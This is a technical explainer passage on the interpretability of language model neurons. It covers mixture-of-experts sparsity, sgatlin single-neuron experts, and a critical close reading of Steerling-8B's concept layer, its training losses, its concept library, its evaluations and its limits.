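Many large language models are already sparse in another way, to save computation. In a mixture of experts, each MLP layer consists of many smaller networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Researchers disagree about whether this also makes the neurons easier to interpret. Korznikov and colleagues, citing Guo and colleagues, write that the active units remain polysemantic. But Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) found in *The Expert Strikes Back* that neurons in experts are consistently less polysemantic than those in dense models.

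Herbst and colleagues compared 12 models on 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and pieces of computer code. For each concept, they picked the few neurons whose activations differed most between examples with and without it, and trained a simple classifier on those neurons. In mixture-of-experts models, the classifier often needed just one neuron from an expert to recognise a concept almost perfectly, while in dense models it usually needed several. A mixture of experts with 1 billion active parameters did better than a dense model from the same family with 7 billion. The advantage was largest in models that use the smallest share of their experts.

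This is good evidence that many concepts have a neuron that tracks them closely. It is weaker evidence about whether that neuron has only one meaning, because the test doesn't measure what else activates it. The neurons Shabalin and Piotrowski studied also detected phrases very well, although those phrases almost never appeared among the examples that activated the neurons most strongly.

The comparison may also favour the experts. For each concept, the researchers used the best layer and the best expert in the model, so the results do not describe a typical neuron. They tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, since it does not process the others. If the router sends an expert mostly legal text, its neurons have fewer chances to show a second meaning. The test still fairly describes how those neurons behave in use, but in that case part of their clarity comes from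 the router.

The two positions are compatible, because neurons in experts can be less polysemantic than neurons in dense networks and still respond to several features. Herbst and colleagues don't claim that experts are entirely monosemantic. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) reports a similar advantage in toy models with artificial data, but leaves open whether it extends to large models.

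Herbst and colleagues prefer to explain whole experts. They had a language model write a label for each one, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, and then tested the label on new passages. Most labels had F1 scores above 0.8. But an expert contains many neurons, so its label can be right even if some of those neurons do something else.

### Experts made of a single neuron

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, shrinks each expert to one neuron and removes its activation function. The resulting layer, called sgatlin, computes

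output = Σ g_i w_i^out (w_i^in · z)

where z is the input. The vectors w_i^in and w_i^out are the weights into and out of neuron i, and g_i is its gating weight. A separate gating network makes all but eight of the gating weights zero, and a full layer adds up the results of several such groups. Once we know the gating weights, the whole layer is a single table of weights multiplied by the input, and ordinary algebra describes exactly what it does.

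The gating network can choose among a million neurons without scoring each one. It computes two lists of 1,000 scores and looks for the best pairs, where each pair corresponds to one neuron. The Sparse Transformer, by contrast, has to compute every activation before it can discard most of them.

Unlike weight sparsity, sgatlin doesn't make a model worse for the same amount of computation. Schug trained language models with up to 4 billion parameters and found that sgatlin was competitive with both dense layers and other mixtures of experts in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between. A model with 1.2 billion parameters had a perplexity of 18.2, which rose to between 20.6 and 21.1 when he gave the neurons one of the usual activation functions. Schug measured computation by the number of calculations, not by hours, and current chips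 are built for dense layers.

Schug used only a small four-layer model, trained on TinyStories, to test how readable the layer is. He explained groups of active neurons instead of single ones. For each token in a new sentence, he searched a collection of other stories for the tokens with the most similar gating weights. The group active for the name "Max" resembled the groups for other names, and the group for "he" resembled one for "she". For "wore", even the closest groups were quite different and had no obvious connection with the word.

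He also tested whether these groups affect what the model predicts. For a prompt such as "The turtle was", he replaced the gating weights with those from a sentence about a different noun and measured how far the prediction moved towards that noun's usual adjective. The effect was moderate, and stronger when he made the change at the noun than at the last word before the prediction. This suggests that the choice of neurons helps the model recall what turtles are like. He did not test what any individual neuron means, and the algebra that describes the layer exactly does not cover how the gating network chooses the neurons.

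## Steerling-8B, a language model with a concept layer

Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from the company Guide Labs, starts from a list of 33,732 named concepts and gives each one a unit, whereas the neurons of the sparse models had no names before training. Guide Labs' February announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), calls it the first interpretable model that can trace any token it generates to its input, to concepts people can understand and to its training data. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) explain the design and report tests of it in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They built the model at Guide Labs, so the measurements below are the developer's own.

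Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, trained on texts in which some of the tokens are hidden and the model has to fill them in. It generates text one block of 64 tokens at a time. The concept layer doesn't require diffusion, and Madsen and colleagues also trained small left-to-right models that have one.

### How the parts add up to a score

The backbone, a transformer with 32 layers, turns the text into a list of 4,096 numbers, h, for each position. An ordinary model would then multiply h by a list of weights, W_y, for each possible token y and add up the products. The result is the token's score. Steerling's concept layer sits just before this last step and splits h into three parts:

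h = k̂ + û + ε

The known part, k̂, is the sum of k_i K_i over all the named concepts, where k_i is the unit's activation (between 0 and 1) and K_i is a vector that the model learned for that concept. The unknown part, û, works the same way, but its concepts have no names and the model chooses them during training. The residual, ε, is whatever remains of h. Because the last step only multiplies and adds, the score splits in the same way:

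score of y = Σ k_i (K_i · W_y) + Σ u_j (U_j · W_y) + ε · W_y

At each position, the finished model uses only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones, so a score has at most 160 concept terms and a residual.

This example uses made-up numbers, and h has two numbers instead of 4,096. Let h be (2, 1), and let the weights be (2, 1) for "robin" and (0, 2) for "rain".

| Part | Activation | Vector | Adds to "robin" | Adds to "rain" |
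|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known: "songbirds" | 0.9 | (1, 0.5) | 2.25 | 0.90 |
| Known: "weather" | 0.1 | (−1, 1) | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| Unknown concept | 0.5 | (2, 0.4) | 2.20 | 0.40 |
| Residual | | (0.2, 0.25) | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| **Total** | | | **5.00** | **2.00** |

If someone switches off "songbirds" and leaves the residual alone, the score of "robin" falls by exactly 2.25. But if the program recalculates the residual, the new residual includes what "songbirds" contributed, and the score goes back to 5.00.

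Madsen and colleagues note in an appendix that the three parts always add up to h. This would be true whatever the vectors were, since the residual is defined as the remainder. If we renamed "songbirds" to "Tuesday" and gave it a random vector, the total for "robin" would still be 5.00. So unless someone intervenes, the last step receives everything the transformer computed, whereas the label predictor in Koh and colleagues' design receives only the concept scores. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* says the layer "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts", which is hard to reconcile with the residual and the unnamed concepts.

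Madsen and colleagues tried leaving out the residual in a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible of four endings, its accuracy levelled off at about 31 percent, compared with about 36 percent with the residual. Guessing gives 25 percent. They decided to keep the residual.

### What the losses ask of each part

The model's main loss measures how well it fills in the hidden tokens. Training also randomly drops some of the residual, so the model can't rely on it for all the information.

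The concept loss compares the known units with labels that say which concepts appear in a chunk of text, usually a few sentences long. The labels don't say which token expresses the concept. The program therefore computes the chance that the concept appears at least once among the chunk's hidden tokens:

chunk score = 1 − Π (1 − k_t)

where k_t is the unit's activation at token t. One confident activation is enough to satisfy a "yes" label, but so are many weak ones. If 75 tokens are hidden, an activation of 0.02 at each gives a chunk score of 0.78. A unit can thus do well on this loss without locating its concept.

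Two further losses train the unknown part. The reconstruction loss trains it to match what is left of h after subtracting the known part given by the labels. The independence loss penalises correlation between the unknown and known parts. However, this loss detects only linear relationships, and Mahinpei and colleagues found that removing correlations between concept units did not stop leakage.

Neither of these losses removes extra information from a known unit. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" unit that also encodes gender. The unit's contribution to a score would be calculated correctly, but its label would be incomplete. The independence loss would train the unknown concepts not to repeat the gender information, but the "sports" unit could keep it.

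To protect against this kind of leakage, they use the labels in place of the model's predictions. Early in training, the known part always comes from the labels, as in Koh and colleagues' independent training. By the end of the first training stage, it comes from the labels half the time. They stop this substitution during the second stage, because the finished model has to work without labels.

The timing of the phase-out seems to matter. When the researchers phased the labels out early in a small model's training, its concept vectors matched their names much less closely (about 2.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.7), although the model filled in text equally well. The match didn't get worse when they phased the labels out later in Steerling-8B's training.

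### Where 33,732 concepts came from

People could not label a trillion tokens by hand, so Madsen and colleagues built an automatic system called Atlas. A language model, Mistral Small 3.1, first assigned free-form tags to 44 million chunks of text. The tags for a passage about Pokémon characters on a fishing trip included "anime", "storytelling" and "fishing-techniques". This step produced about 14 million different tags.

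A program sorted the tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning and removed about 17,000 incoherent ones. Mistral then wrote a name and description for each remaining cluster, and the program merged near-duplicates. The researchers trained a smaller model to assign the resulting concepts to new text. This annotator labelled about 11 billion chunks, or 1.5 trillion tokens. The first stage of Steerling's training used 1.2 trillion.

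The paper gives several figures for the number of concepts, which fit together as follows:

| Kind of concept | Number |
|---|---|
| Topics found by clustering the tags | about 33,606 |
| Tones, references to demographic groups and alignment categories, from fixed lists | about 126 |
| **All known concepts** | **33,732** |
| Unknown concepts (three for each known one) | 101,196 |
| **All concepts** | **134,928** |

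The paper sometimes gives 33,732 as the size of the clustered library alone, but its breakdown shows that this total includes the fixed lists. Its figure of more than a hundred thousand concepts must include the unknown ones. Only a quarter of the concepts had names before training.

Mistral also graded the labels on a scale from 1 (the concept is absent) through 3 (moderately present) to 5 (central to the text). The original tags averaged 3.62 and the annotator's labels 2.94. People who rated small samples gave scores about 0.4 points higher. So the labels that Steerling learned from are usually relevant but often name something minor in the text. The concept loss also treats every concept the annotator left out as absent, though the annotator may have missed some.

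### Do people recognise the concepts?

Since a language model named the clusters, the names might sound sensible without describing anything a person would recognise. To test this, Madsen and colleagues collected the words that are unusually common in text labelled with a concept, measured by

lift = P(word | concept) / P(word)

If "beak" made up 0.2 percent of the words in text about songbirds and 0.01 percent of words overall, its lift would be 20.

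They chose 100 concepts from across the library, ten from each of its nine largest subject areas and ten from the rest. Nine people, who saw only the word lists, named each list and rated whether its words formed a recognisable concept. They judged the words recognisable as a concept in 55 percent of the ratings, borderline in 27 percent, and incoherent or noisy in 17 percent. Agreement among the raters was moderate, with an intraclass correlation of 0.43, where 1 means perfect agreement and about 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

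In the second part, eight people rated how well different names fitted the word lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by people in the first part averaged 3.50. Names borrowed from similar concepts got 2.72 or 2.08, which shows that the raters weren't accepting every plausible name.

This is good evidence that Mistral can name a list of words about as well as a person can. But the study covered only 34 concepts, one in a thousand of those in the library, and Madsen and colleagues say it doesn't certify individual concepts. More importantly, it didn't involve Steerling-8B's units. The words came from text that the annotator had labelled, so we can't tell from the study whether the model's unit for "songbirds" responds to songbirds.

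### Four measurements of the layer

Madsen and colleagues measured the concept layer after the main training, after a second stage with more mathematics and code, and after training to follow instructions.

| Measure | After main training | After second stage | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
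| Share of scores from concepts | 85.1% | 87.6% | 89.3% |
| Match between vectors and names (1–5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

Steerling's low concept loss is very weak evidence that its units detect their concepts. Nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given chunk, so a low loss is easy to get. In a test, the annotator assigned about eight concepts per chunk. A program that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, would have a loss of about 0.0022, which is the same as Steerling's when rounded to three decimal places. An AUC for each unit would be much more informative.

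The independence loss has no natural scale. Doubling the size of both the known and unknown parts would make it 16 times as high without changing the relationship between them. The loss is therefore most useful for comparing stages of one model. Instruction training raised it by more than the second stage had lowered it.

The share of scores from concepts is the easiest to misread, because it counts named and unnamed concepts together:

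share = (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y|) / (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y| + |ε · W_y|)

For "robin" in the example above, this share is 87 percent, close to Steerling's own figure, but the named concepts account for only 43 percent. The share could still be 87 percent if it came entirely from unknown concepts. Someone reading the explanation would want to know the named share by itself and how often the model would choose a different token without the other two parts.

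People can try to explain the unknown concepts after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports finding thousands of new concepts this way, including British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages. This is useful, but people have to work out what these units mean one at a time, as they do with the neurons of an ordinary network.

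For the last measure, a program lists the tokens whose scores a concept's vector raises most, and Mistral rates how well they match the concept's name. A 4 means that most of the tokens fit, and a 3 means that many don't. This is the best evidence in the table that the names mean something, especially since no loss in the main training directly rewarded this match. The measure is based on the weights, so it shows how a unit affects the output, much like the check on the base64 neuron in the one-layer SoLU model, but it doesn't show what activates the unit. Many units could also be bad despite the average of 3.8, which would be the same if 60 percent of them scored 5 and the rest scored 2.

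### Whether larger models are easier to read

Madsen and colleagues trained many smaller models and found that all four measures improved as they used more computation. They conclude that a model built this way becomes easier to understand as it grows.

The budgets the researchers list for models with a concept layer run from 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ calculations, a factor of about 31, although they describe the experiment as covering three orders of magnitude of computation. Steerling-8B used nearly 250 times as much computation as the largest of these models. The researchers extended the trends to Steerling's size once from computation alone and once from the number of parameters and tokens.

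| Measure | Predicted from computation | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence loss | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Share from concepts | 91.5% | 84.4% | 87.6% |
| Match with names | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

The text of the paper says that the independence loss turned out better than predicted, but this is true only of the first of two predictions. The loss was much worse than the second, which fitted the small models more closely. The match with names fell slightly short of both predictions. At 3.77, it was hardly better than the roughly 3.7 that a model with 1.5 billion parameters had reached in a much shorter test run. The trend in the small models is real, but Steerling-8B is weak evidence that it continues in larger models.

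### What the layer costs

The concept layer makes up about 4 percent of Steerling-8B's parameters. If the list of concepts stays the same length, the layer's share shrinks as models grow. In the smallest models, with a backbone of about 10 million parameters, the layer made up 89 percent.

On seven standard tests, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 percent before instruction training. Six open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computation, averaged 57.8 percent, so Steerling's average was about 10 percent lower. The best of them, OLMo 2 7B, averaged nearly 16 points more than Steerling. Steerling beat the two weakest, LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, only because of GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Both averaged higher than Steerling on the other six tests.

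After instruction training the gap was wider. Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 percent on six tests, compared with 45.4 for five similar models.

Neither comparison isolates the concept layer's effect on performance, because the models also differ in their training data and in how they generate text. That would require a second 8-billion-parameter model with the same training and no concept layer. Comparing the small models comes closer to isolating this effect, because Madsen and colleagues trained versions with and without the layer. They estimate that the layer shifts the trend by a small, fixed amount. But the smallest models had a concept list far too big for their size, which they acknowledge makes the trend look steeper than it probably is.

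### Adding a concept to see what happens

If a unit's label is accurate, adding the unit's vector to the model's internal numbers should make the model write about that concept. Madsen and colleagues tested this with 72 randomly chosen concepts after the main training. A language model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and, separately, for quality. Adding the vector scored 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for quality. Naming the concept in the prompt instead scored lower for the concept, at 0.91, but higher for quality, at 1.59.

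So adding a concept's vector often pushes the text towards that concept, but somewhat lowers the text's quality. For about a third of the concepts, mostly less common ones, the concept's own unit stayed near zero however strongly the researchers added its vector. A unit's vector determines what the unit adds to the output, but separate weights determine when it activates, so adding the vector does not necessarily activate the unit. The researchers attributed the problem to the lack of such additions in training. In the second stage they trained the model to respond to them, which raised the scores to 1.25 and 1.06. Even after this training, a unit may still respond to the wrong things in ordinary text.

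Removing a concept also affects unrelated tokens, because its vector contributes to the score of every token in the vocabulary. When the researchers subtracted the vector for academic and commercial publishing, tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. They now subtract only the vector's positive contributions to token scores.

The explanation also starts very late in the calculation. The concept layer reads h only after the backbone's 32 layers have run, and none of the units in those layers has a name. If those layers have already selected "robin", the "songbirds" unit may be responding to that selection, and its 2.25 points would explain little about why the model selected it. Madsen and colleagues say clearly that they don't claim to explain every neuron. Their guarantee covers only specific questions, such as how much each concept added to a score.

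A forum post titled *Steerling-8B* raises the related worry that training units to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts don't affect its decisions. An active unit does change the scores, which partly addresses this worry, but the change may not depend on the concept in the label. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls Steerling-8B the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design, and uses it as an example of how to draw such models as diagrams. Neither source reports its own measurements of the units to compare with the developer's. Outsiders can make such measurements because Guide Labs has published software for running the model, though not for training it.

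### Earlier models of this kind

The split into known and unknown concepts comes from concept bottleneck generative models, which Ismail and colleagues introduced in 2024. These models generate data instead of classifying it, and no list of concepts can cover everything in a picture, so they add an unnamed channel for the rest. A loss pushes the unnamed vectors toward right angles with the named ones. Ismail and colleagues later applied the approach to models of proteins.

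Other researchers have built concept bottlenecks for ordinary text, but with much shorter lists of concepts. According to Madsen and colleagues, Sun and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT define the concepts for particular tasks, such as "sport" and "business" for sorting news stories. A person could check every unit in a list that short, which would be hard with 33,732.

Backpack language models, introduced in 2023, have no named concepts. They give each word in the vocabulary several vectors, which often correspond to different senses or uses of the word. The model predicts the next word from a weighted sum of the vectors of all the words so far. There is no residual, so the vectors account for the whole score. A word's vectors are the same in every sentence, so a person can study them once. But people still have to work out what each vector means, and an ordinary transformer computes the weights.
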